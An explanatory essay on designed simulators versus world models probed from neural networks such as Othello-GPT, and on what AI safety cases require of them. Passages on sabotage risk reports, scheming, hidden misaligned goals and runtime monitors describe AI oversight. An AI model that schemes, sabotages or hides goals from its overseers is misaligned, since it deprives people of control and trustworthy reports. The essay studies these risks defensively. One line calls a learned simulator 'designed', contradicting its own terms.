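# What a designed simulator can do that a world model read out of a neural network cannot

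## What are a designed simulator and a read-out world model?

A world model is a representation of some part of the world that can be used to work out what state that part is in or what will happen to it next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small model of their surroundings in their heads and use it to test actions before taking them. Anyone arguing that an AI agent is safe also needs some kind of world model, because they have to predict what the agent's actions will cause.

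A designed simulator is a program whose makers wrote down its state variables and the rules for how they change. It can run from any state it can represent. A read-out world model is an estimate of the state of the world, decoded from the internal numbers of a neural network inside the agent, one built without a separate world-model component. Neural networks appear to form internal representations of the situations they process, and researchers have learned to decode some of them. Both kinds of model produce a description of the world that a person can read, but they are not interchangeable.

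The term "world model" adds to the confusion. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on its meaning and separated two uses. Some researchers mean a tool for understanding, which compresses observations into a representation of the present situation. Others mean a tool for prediction, which they judge by how well it simulates future states of the world.

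### Othello as a program

Othello is small enough to show both kinds of model in full. Two players share a board of 64 squares. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, play starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that at least one horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips every disc trapped this way to their own colour. A player who can move must do so, and otherwise loses the turn. The game ends when neither side can move, and the colour with more discs wins.

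To turn these rules into a simulator, a programmer first decides what the state is. For Othello, it is the content of each square (black, white or empty) and whose turn it is. The program then needs a starting state, a rule that determines which moves are legal, and an update rule that returns the state after a move. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), in which a language model writes game simulators in Python, calls the two rules `get_legal_actions(state)` and `apply_action(state, action)`. A function like `apply_action`, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, is called a transition function.

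In the starting state of the Federation's sample game, the first function returns four moves for Black: C4, D3, E6 and F5. If Black plays C4, the second function puts a black disc there, searches outwards from it in all eight directions, and finds a single white disc on D4 with a black disc behind it. It flips D4, passes the turn to White and returns a board with four black discs and one white. If White answers with C3, the function flips D4 back, and each side has three discs. Only discs in direct line with the newly placed disc may flip, and a disc that ends up trapped as a side effect of other flips stays as it is. A programmer who overlooked that last clause would have a faulty simulator, but could find the fault by comparing the code with the rulebook.

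The functions accept any arrangement of discs, so a user can start from any position, including one that no legal game produces. The experiments in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) change the colour of one disc after a real opening of 20 moves, then use the legal moves on the altered board as the standard of correctness, whether or not legal play could reach that board. A user can also change the rules. The same paper introduces three simplified variants of the game, and one rule change cuts the average number of discs flipped per move from 2.2 to 0.27.

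The paper also distinguishes a simulator's state from the observations it outputs. In Othello, the state is the board and the observation is the latest move. Anyone who receives only the moves has to reconstruct the board, which takes some work because a typical move flips two discs.

### Othello-GPT and its activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) put a neural network in this position. The network, Othello-GPT, is similar to the models behind chatbots but small, with eight layers and about 25 million adjustable weights. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four centre squares are full from the start). Each game is written as a sequence of these words, and the network was trained only to predict the next word.

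The researchers trained the main version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and a second version on championship games drawn from a set of about 140,000. Both versions started with random weights. The researchers did not give them the rules, a picture of the board, or information about which squares are neighbours, and did not train them to win.

It still learned to play legally. On games held back from training, the synthetic version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether memory could explain this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. The error rate on test games was still only 0.02%. Since those sequences were not in the training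 data, the network must have been computing something from the moves, and the obvious candidate is the state of the board.

A search for a board has to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Othello-GPT converts each move into a list of 512 numbers. Its eight layers then run one after another, each adding its results to the list for every move and drawing on the lists for earlier moves. After the last layer, a final step converts the list for the latest move into 60 scores, one for each possible next move. None of the 512 numbers is labeled, and no part of the network is set aside for storing a board.

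A probe is a small classifier or regression that someone trains to predict a chosen variable from activations. In the linear version used by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the probe for one square has the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of 512 activations at one layer and $W$ is a table of weights that produces three weighted sums. The softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities for three labels. With 64 squares, the complete probe has 512 × 64 × 3, or 98,304, weights.

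Training the probe takes a large collection of games. For each position, the experimenter runs the moves through Othello-GPT and records the activations, then works out the true board and adjusts $W$ until the probe's labels agree with it. The network's weights do not change. After training, the experimenter can get a decoded board for a new game by feeding in the moves, applying $W$ to the activations and taking the most probable label for each square.

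The choice of labels affected how complex the probe had to be. Li, Hopkins and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty, and needed a small two-layer network as their probe. Nanda and colleagues instead used "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it is, and a linear probe then labelled up to 99.6% of squares correctly. For the two-move opening described above, a correct read-out would mark three squares as "mine", three as "yours" and 58 as "empty".

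The best-known read-out world model gets its training labels from a designed simulator. The labels are the true boards, which a program produces by playing out the moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues say they chose the board as their target partly because such a program is easy to write.

### A definition of the read-out

Othello-GPT gave people a concrete case to debate, but it did not settle what counts as finding a world model inside a network. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offered a definition that experimenters can test. It can be drawn as a diagram with two routes from the world to a simplified picture of it. They illustrate the definition with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner, and it also fits Othello-GPT.

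| Part of the diagram | Robot vacuum cleaner | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| World, $W$ | A real living room | The game in progress |
| Observation function, $\alpha$ | The camera | Writing down the moves |
| Network input, $X$ | Camera images | The list of moves |
| Network state, $Z$ | Activations inside the control network | Activations at one layer |
| Simplified world, $M$ | The robot's state on a floor plan | 64 labelled squares |
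| Network output | Signals to the motors | Scores for the next move |

The direct route goes from $W$ to $M$ through a modelling function $\varphi_1$: look at the real room and mark the robot's position on the plan. The indirect route passes through the network. The camera observes the room, the first part of the network ($f_1$) turns the image into activations, and a simple map $g$ turns the activations into a position on the plan. The network state contains a world model if both routes arrive at the same place:

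$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In practice no network satisfies this exactly, so a good approximation is enough. For Othello, $g$ is the probe and $\varphi_1$ is the program that computes the true board.

The most important word in the definition is "simple". If $g$ could be any function, one could pick any function of the activations and declare its output to be the model. A powerful decoder might also compute the board itself, by replaying the game from information about the moves that survives in the activations, so decoding the board would not show that the network had computed it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require the experimenter to fix a class of simple functions in advance, such as linear ones.

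They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can extract it directly from the input. In Othello, for example, whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its name appears in the list of moves, which a linear function of the input can compute. Decoding occupancy from the activations would therefore reveal very little, so the interesting thing to decode is the colours. A world model is "emergent" only if it doesn't follow trivially from the output. If the task is to measure the sentiment of a text, for example, a representation of sentiment is unsurprising.

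The definition requires only a represented state, and its omission of how actions change that state matters just as much for safety. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that they leave the effects of actions for future work, and that a network can qualify without being able to simulate anything. The diagram has an arrow from the network state to $M$, but none from $M$ and an action to the next $M$. A read-out of Othello-GPT therefore gives a user the board, but no equivalent of `apply_action` to call.

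Othello-GPT's architecture gives some reason to doubt that a better probe would find the update rule inside the network. A simulator reaches the board after move 30 by updating the board after move 29. Nanda and colleagues point out that a network of this type would need as many layers as a game has moves to work that way, and Othello-GPT has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves. They did find that a probe can decode which discs the latest move flipped, which is the difference between one board and the next. But this is only a record of a move already in the input, and a user can't learn from it what some other move would do to some other board.

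Adding a move to the list, running the network again and decoding a second board would look like a simulation for many purposes. However, this only works where there is a list of moves to add to, because the network takes a history of play as input, whereas `apply_action` takes a board.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue in *From States to Dynamics* that decoding states alone reveals little about how a network captures the structure of its data. To look for the rules themselves, they trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations to separate legal from illegal moves. The probes did this accurately and could also distinguish three kinds of violation: a disc on an occupied square, a disc that traps nothing, and a move out of turn. This is closer to dynamics than a decoded board is, but the probes only classify a move and don't give the user the position that follows.

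Whether to call something with no update rule a "world model" is partly a matter of taste. The Shanghai team defines a world model as a compressed model of state transitions in the physical world, and a decoded board would not meet that definition. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish a weak sense from a strong one. In the weak sense, someone can decode the state of the world from a network's activations. In the strong sense, the representation must also be coherent, play a causal part in the network's behaviour and support generalisation to new situations. Even the strong sense does not require a function that a user can call.

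### Learned simulators

A learned simulator is a third kind of model, between the written program and the decoded board. It is a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides the field mainly into explicit world models, which have a transition model that one can query directly, and implicit ones, which "do not expose a standalone dynamics function". Any predictive structure in an implicit model is spread through its representations. Othello-GPT is an implicit model.

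The learned simulator built by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber is an early example of a designed simulator. An encoder network compresses each image from the environment into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network takes the latent state, the action and a running memory of earlier steps, and predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state. The designers train the encoder first, then the predictor. The system can then run without the environment. It samples a next latent state, uses that as the current one, chooses another action, and repeats the process for as many steps as the user wants. In later systems such as the Dreamer family, the encoder takes the history into account, and the model also predicts rewards and whether the episode will continue.

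A learned simulator therefore has the update rule that a read-out lacks. It is also clear where to find the model, since, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note, the designers of such a system decide where the model sits and how it learns. But its latent state has no labels. In the Othello program, the entry for D4 holds the colour of the disc on D4 because a programmer gave it that meaning, whereas no one has given a meaning to the seventh number in a latent state of, say, 32 numbers. Some learned simulators include a decoder that turns latent states back into images, which a person can inspect, but an image doesn't list named quantities. To find out whether the latent state records the distance to a wall, one would have to train a probe on it, which raises the same read-out problem as any other neural network.

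A simulator can count as designed even if a machine wrote its code. In WorldCoder, a system that van Duijn and colleagues describe, an agent explores an environment, and a language model writes a Python program to reproduce what the agent has observed, revising it until its output is correct. The program's model of the world comes from data, as in a learned simulator, but it counts as designed here because it is a transition function in readable code, with named variables, that a person can check line by line.

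### Two different claims

A designed simulator is its makers' claim about the world. If `apply_action` returns an Othello board with four black discs after C4, anyone with a board and a rulebook can play the move and compare the result. If the boards differ, the simulator is wrong. A simulator of a game can match the game perfectly, because the rules fully define it. A simulator of a living room will be wrong in places, but it is still judged against the real room.

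A read-out is a claim about what one network represents. Suppose the decoded board shows a square as "mine" when the disc on it belongs to the opponent. The probe may have misread the activations, or it may have read them correctly while the network itself represents the board incorrectly. In the second case the read-out is accurate, even though the board it shows is wrong. To draw a conclusion about the disc, one must also assume that the network's representation matches the world in that situation, which the probe does not establish.

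## What does a safety case need from a world model?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power have long written them, and AI developers have begun to as well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most capable AI models, quotes a standard definition under which a system must be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for a robot in one warehouse therefore doesn't cover the same robot in a hospital.

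### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence establishes facts, and can include test results or simulation output. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The writers of a safety case split a large claim into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly, and they state the assumptions the reasoning depends on.

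Suppose that a company wants to show that its warehouse robot will not enter an occupied aisle. Its case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot will not enter an aisle while a person is in it |
| Sub-claim on sensing | Cameras detect everyone in or near an aisle |
| Sub-claim on prediction | Before each move, the software works out where the robot and the people could be next |
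| Sub-claim on response | If a move could take the robot into an occupied aisle, the software brakes instead, and the robot stops in time |
| Evidence | Camera tests, braking tests, comparisons of predicted and measured movements |
| Assumptions | The floor is dry, people enter aisles only at the ends, and nobody moves faster than 2.5 metres per second |

The safety case needs the world model for the prediction step. The cameras show where people are now, and the brakes work when the software applies them, but the company also has to predict whether a move made now will lead to a collision a second later. Running the robot for a year and counting incidents would be a poor substitute for a model, because the record would provide little evidence about a new warehouse layout and collecting it would expose people to the danger that the case is supposed to rule out.

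Any world model in a safety case simplifies the world. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, ask the writers of a case to list these simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Their trial concerned RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. Treating a person as a dot with a top speed may be true enough for deciding when a robot should brake, but useless for predicting whether the person will drop a box.

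### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed making the prediction step mathematical. The scheme has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The AI system's outputs must pass this verification before they take effect.

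To see how the components work together, suppose the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second and is 3 metres from the entrance to aisle 7. A worker is 3 metres from the other end, walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The AI controller proposes to drive into the aisle.

1. The world model predicts that the robot will reach the aisle after 1.5 seconds. At their present speed, the worker would arrive after 2 seconds, but people speed up, so the model allows any speed up to 2.5 metres per second. The worker could then arrive after 1.2 seconds.
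2. The specification forbids the robot from entering an aisle with a person in it.
3. The verifier looks for a proof that driving on satisfies the specification. There is none, because the worker might get there first.
4. The verifier then checks braking. If the robot slows by 1 metre per second every second, it needs $v^2/2a = 2$ metres to stop. It stops a metre short of the aisle, so the verifier can prove that braking is safe.

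Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, calls this kind of model a "sound overapproximation" in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The model does not predict exactly what the worker will do, but the range of possibilities it allows includes what really happens. Write $R(s,a)$ for the set of states that could really follow from state $s$ and action $a$, and $M(s,a)$ for the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

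$$R(s,a) \subseteq M(s,a)$$

If the model is sound and every state in $M(s,a)$ is safe, then every state in $R(s,a)$ is safe too. The verifier can prove that every state in $M(s,a)$ is safe, but it cannot prove that the model is sound. Evidence of soundness has to come from comparing the model with the real warehouse.

Proofs also differ in strength. Ammann distinguishes a proof that something never happens from a proof that its probability stays below some limit. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would approach a correct limit if the computation ran long enough, so the estimate may be wrong at any moment.

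Critics have objected that such proofs will cover only short periods, but Ammann replies that this can be enough when a simple backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that the backup could still prevent harm after the next few steps. In the example, the robot can keep going for another half second because it can still brake in time until it is 2 metres from the aisle. If the worker turns back during that half second, the robot does not need to brake at all.

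A proof relative to a world model can still leave people in danger. If a worker sprints at 4 metres per second, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover the situation, because that speed is outside the model's assumptions. The specification may also be wrong. The specification above permits a person to walk into an aisle that the robot has already entered, which is probably not what the company intended, and proving that the robot meets the specification would not reveal the mistake. A proof about a robot with good brakes also doesn't cover a robot with worn ones. Andrew Dickson, a critic whom Ammann quotes, gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered the internal workings of the onboard software and not the physical process of landing.

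Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model, and suggests adding a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches the system to a more cautious mode when they disagree. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, objected in a comment on Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if one really believed there was a guarantee. This is a fair complaint about the word "guaranteed" but not about the design, because the proof assumes that nobody moves faster than 2.5 metres per second, and a monitor can check whether that is still true.

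According to the proposal, the world model used for verification need not be the one inside the AI system. The system may not have a world model, or may have one that nobody can extract. The proof concerns the effects of the system's outputs, so it does not depend on how the system chose them. A designed simulator could therefore fill this role without anyone reading a world model out of the system. Ammann adds that developers could reuse one world model for several AI systems, which would spread the cost of building it.

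### Would the world model have to be as capable as the AI?

In an online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic argued that a world model good enough to check a capable AI would probably need "nearly as much intelligence as our AI has". If the AI writes software, for example, the world model must tell safe code from code with an undiscovered security hole to predict whether running a program would cause harm. A cautious model that can't tell them apart will reject every program.

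A defender of the proposal replied that the model only has to predict the variables in the safety specification, and only for the outputs that the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow, even if the AI that designed the chemical knows many things that the model leaves out. The defender called the necessary ability "narrow but deep". The critic was not persuaded, because a safety variable can depend on almost anything in the world, so predicting it may be as hard as predicting everything.

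The defender is right when a simple limit makes harder predictions unnecessary, as in the warehouse example. The worker cannot reach aisle 7 in less than 1.2 seconds, so a simple model can check a much more capable controller without predicting whether the worker will go there. No simple model could predict that, because it depends on the worker's plans, their mood and perhaps a phone call. The critic's argument is much stronger for security holes in arbitrary code, where nobody has an equally simple limit.

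Even where such limits exist, a cautious model also rules out harmless actions. Ammann gives the example of checking whether a virus could infect people by comparing each of its proteins with those on the surface of human cells. This check would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. Ammann recommends the approach for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Proving that an AI will not manipulate people would require that kind of model, and the post doesn't explain how to build one.

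Safeguarded AI, the main public programme based on these ideas, has since changed direction. The British research agency ARIA funds the programme, which began in 2024 to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that general AI models were improving so quickly that the programme no longer needed to train specialised ones, and would expand its mathematical tools instead. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and had made cybersecurity the initial focus (*Safeguarded AI*, 2026). Software is easier to start with because earlier projects have already verified working programs. Ammann also expects specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to check as AI systems take over finding proofs, and many of those assumptions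 are in the world model.

### Four capabilities

The warehouse case depends on four capabilities of its world model, and each supports a different step in the argument.

The software has to compare driving on with braking, so the model must answer counterfactual queries. A user must be able to give it a state, change one action or the value of one variable, keep the rest fixed, and get back what would follow. The company can test this by staging the changed situation, with a dummy in place of the worker, and comparing the result with the prediction. Without this capability, the sub-claim on response has no support, because the software might correctly represent aisle 7 as occupied but couldn't predict what would happen if the robot drove on or braked. Accident records can't supply that prediction because they don't include the collisions the robot avoided by braking. Some safety specifications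 are also counterfactual. Ammann's example limits the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

The company also has to justify applying its test results to the working warehouse, which requires coverage. A model covers a set of situations if its makers have declared the set, a user can tell whether a new situation belongs to it, and tests on situations drawn from it show that errors stay within a stated limit. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 prediction in 1,000 has an error above the limit, the company would need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If the makers haven't declared a set, or users can't tell which situations belong to it, the test results don't support claims about situations that weren't tested.

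The same problem can affect a whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues looked at whether RobotCorp could reuse a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that one of its AI models could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing goals of its own. But the case covered only deployment inside Google, under Google's oversight. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

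Companies update their software, so the variables must also keep their meaning. A variable keeps its meaning if the same procedure for reading it, applied unchanged to the old and new versions of the AI system, matches the real quantity within the same error limit. The procedure is to look up a named variable in a simulator or, for a read-out, to apply a frozen probe, which is one trained on the old version and left unchanged. The company can keep a set of labelled situations and repeat the comparison after every update. Suppose that "occupied" used to mean that someone was in the aisle, but after retraining it means that someone in the aisle is moving. The robot could then drive towards a person kneeling at a shelf while every check in the software still passed. Without stable variables, the company can't apply its old evidence to the new version and has to start testing again. Lee and colleagues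 note that many organisations build on AI models owned by other companies, which can change them without notice.

Finally, the case combines many predictions into one claim, so it must be possible to check predicted consequences against each other. This requires the model to express its predictions in shared, named quantities, and the company to write down in advance some rules that any correct set of predictions must satisfy. One such rule is that a person can't be in two aisles at once. Another is that predicting two seconds in one go should give the same result as predicting one second and then continuing from there:

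$$F(s, a \text{ then } b) = F(F(s,a), b)$$

where $F$ is the transition function. The test is to generate many predictions and count how often they break the rules. Suppose one prediction has the robot stopping a metre before aisle 7, and another, from the same state and action, has it blocking the aisle. Each looks plausible alone, but they can't both be true, and the company can't combine them into one claim about the robot. Passing the test does not show that the predictions are correct, since a simulator with the wrong braking force can be perfectly consistent.

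### What published safety arguments ask of read-outs

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to publish their own safety arguments, which use read-outs for a different purpose. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work or decisions. The company argued that this risk was "very low but not negligible", according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

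Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026 for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to the newsletter SavvyMonk, its assessment combined simulated scenarios, monitoring of real use inside the company, and interpretability investigations, which study a network's internal workings. It found no evidence of "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The interpretability evidence helps to determine whether the model has a harmful goal that its behaviour does not reveal. It is not used to predict what would happen in the world if the model took some action. Anthropic assessed consequences separately by listing pathways to harm, such as subtly shaping the information that reaches government officials. For each pathway, it considered how often the model would have to act maliciously and how difficult the actions would be.

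A read-out used in this way needs a known detection rate but not a transition function. Suppose a method finds hidden goals half the time when they exist and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then only halves the odds that there is a hidden goal. To know the detection rate, the developer has to test the method on models whose goals are known, and then argue that the results carry over to the new model. The read-out therefore needs coverage again, and it also needs stable meaning if the developer reuses a probe from an earlier model.

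Interpretability is still a limited foundation for a safety case. Lee and colleagues count "mechanistic" evidence, which concerns a system's internal workings, as one of seven families of evidence. But they write that nobody can yet interpret the internal mechanisms of large networks in causal terms, so arguments that depend on understanding each component, as in traditional engineering, don't fully apply.

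External reviewers judge this evidence as part of the whole argument. For the 2025 pilot, METR read the unredacted drafts and obtained further nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Anthropic reported that METR and an internal review team agreed with its assessment of the risk but had doubts about some of the reasoning and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, assessed whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. It found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

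METR (2026) was more critical of a different argument in a May review. Anthropic had reported that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low, but METR did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion".

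## What does a successful read-out show about the network?

Li and colleagues used linear probes to read the board from Othello-GPT, with black, white and empty as labels. Their error rate never fell below 20%, which was only slightly better than on a network with random weights. When Nanda and colleagues introduced relative labels instead, linear probes became highly accurate by the fourth layer.

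Suppose the activations contain one number $t$ for whose turn it is (+1 for Black, −1 for White) and another number $r$ for whose disc is on D4 (+1 for the player to move, −1 for the opponent). The disc is black when $t \times r = +1$. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, and no weighted sum of $t$ and $r$ equals their product, so it cannot recover the colour. A two-layer probe can, because it can compute the product. A linear probe is enough for the relative labels, which depend only on $r$.

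A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent something, because the experimenter may have looked for it in the wrong form. A successful probe can also mislead.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Much of an Othello board is easy to guess. Early in the game most squares are empty, and a disc often still has the colour of the player who placed it. A probe could score well on such squares even if the network never computed which discs a move flips.

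Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a declared set of simple inputs, without using the network. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from everything the network receives. The headroom is the gap between them, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

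A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and a share of 1 means it recovers everything it could. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

Garg built three baselines for Othello, each using more information than the last, but none simulates flips. The strictest uses who placed the disc on each square and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour.

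| Accuracy per square | Black/white/empty | Mine/yours/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor from move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Floor that adds the most recent moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Floor that adds who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on Othello-GPT | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Share of headroom recovered above the strictest floor | −30% | 92% |

The linear black/white/empty probe's accuracy of 0.745 is above chance (0.46) but below the score from placement alone, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks flips. The mine/yours/empty probe gives strong evidence, because it recovers most of what only flips can explain. Garg also trained linear probes on the placement information and the activations together. Adding the activations changed accuracy by −0.001 for black/white/empty and +0.18 for mine/yours/empty.

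The floor is only about 65% accurate on occupied squares, so much of its score comes from empty ones. Garg notes that a floor that approximated flips with rules of thumb would score higher and leave the probe with a smaller share. The 92% is therefore a share of what placement can't explain, and a fairly crude method might achieve some of it.

The ceiling, the highest score a probe could get from the input, matters when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier data. The score of a probe for one internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the noisier data contained less information about the quantity. The probe's score stayed at about four fifths of the ceiling, so the drop was not evidence that the representation had broken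 down.

Garg then applied floors to three well-known claims about language models, with mixed results:

- **Geography.** Earlier researchers had decoded the coordinates of places from Llama 2, a family of language models, using only the activations for each place's name. Spelling alone explained 61% of the variation for places around the world and 46% for US places, since names often contain clues. The probes still recovered 63–77% of the headroom, so the claim holds at those scales. It doesn't hold for New York City, where the probes explained 22% and 36% of the variation in two sizes of the model, and spelling explained 33%.
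- **Truth.** Probes for whether a statement is true reached 97% when trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations. A floor based on wording scored 49% on the same test, about the same as guessing. This is good evidence, but it doesn't extend to every pair of topics. Probes trained on statements about cities scored 75% on negated versions in one model and only 37% in a larger one.
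- **User traits.** Probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. The wording of the conversations gave 92–98%. AI models had written these conversations while playing users with the traits in question, so the clues were in the text. The scores can't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

Nobody knows how well the best possible predictor would do in these cases, so the ceiling is a guess. Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share. A better floor would also lower the shares, so they are approximate.

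### From squares to whole boards

A probe with 98.6% accuracy sounds nearly perfect, but that figure is for one square. If errors on different squares were independent, the chance of decoding a whole board correctly would be

$$0.986^{64} \approx 0.41$$

More than half of the decoded boards would contain a mistake. Garg trained these probes on relatively little data, so their accuracy understates what a probe can do. Cao and colleagues used more data and reached 99.4% accuracy per square, which would make about 68% of boards entirely correct.

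Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. A move can flip several discs in a line, so a network that misses the capture may get all of them wrong together. Mistakes about colour also can't be spread evenly through the game, because a board with six discs has fewer discs to get wrong than a board with fifty. Both effects concentrate the errors on fewer boards, so more boards have none. The true share of fully correct boards is probably above 41%, but it can't be calculated from the average accuracy alone. At 98.6% accuracy, a board has 0.9 wrong squares on average. About 10% of boards would be fully correct if those errors were spread as thinly as possible, and 98.6% would be if they were concentrated on as few boards as possible.

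Counting whole boards would settle this, but studies of Othello-GPT usually report accuracy per square. Walker and Lyons (2026) used the stricter count for chess in *Chess-World-Model*. Their networks predict 75 labels after each move, including the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is and which castling moves remain available, and a prediction counts as correct only if all 75 are right. However, these networks learned to output the board directly, so their scores don't show how well a probe would recover whole boards from a network that learned only to predict moves.

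Othello-GPT's play doesn't provide the missing evidence either. Its top prediction is almost always legal, but a network can find one legal move by knowing only part of the board. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 complete games, and 885 contained no illegal moves.

The difference between per-square and whole-board accuracy matters for safety arguments. Suppose a company decodes which of 64 warehouse aisles are occupied, with 98.6% accuracy for each aisle. On average, it would get nearly one aisle wrong in every snapshot. That may be good enough for a question about aisle 7, but a claim that a robot's whole route is clear depends on many aisles at once.

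### A variable can be decodable without being used

Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain the variable. The network might compute the board as a by-product and produce its moves some other way. Garg's method can't rule this out, because it measures information without testing how the network uses it.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a stricter standard from the philosophical literature, on which an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the network's behaviour and helps explain why the network succeeds at its task. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. When researchers raised its activation to ten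 times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, which shows that the feature affected the model's behaviour and did not merely correlate with the bridge.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) ran a similar test on Othello-GPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. When they edited the board encoded in the network's activations, its predicted moves changed to match the edited board with almost no errors.

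The same paper provides evidence about how the network stores the board. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg built a probe that learns one short list of numbers for each square, another for each label, and a shared rule for combining them. It has 56,582 weights instead of the ordinary probe's 98,304 and still reaches 99% accuracy. The lists for the squares also reflect the rows and columns of the board, although nobody gave the network information about which squares are neighbours. This suggests that the network stores all the squares in a common format, more like a program's array than 192 unrelated facts.

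How much to conclude from this is partly a philosophical question. The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network understands if "understanding" means using a representation within a specified domain. It warns against also crediting the network with the ability to form new models of other things, since a system can reason well with one model but be unable to acquire another.

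### Does Othello-GPT update the board by general rules?

A network could use an accurate board without having a general rule for updating it. In an Othello program, one loop handles every square. Othello-GPT might do something equivalent, or it might combine many narrow rules that happen to cover most positions.

The decoded board changes as the rules require. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions in which a move flips exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move that leaves the disc alone. The probe's output for the disc differed sharply between the two moves, by about 14 log-odds units. But this result would be the same whether one general rule or hundreds of narrow ones had produced the flip.

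In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two versions of Othello at once. In one pair of versions, a capture flips every trapped disc under the normal rules but only the two at the ends of the line under the other rules. The networks used largely the same representation of the board for both versions. They also represented which game was being played, and changing that signal switched the rules they applied. So the update depends on which rules are in force, but this doesn't show whether the networks apply either set in a general way.

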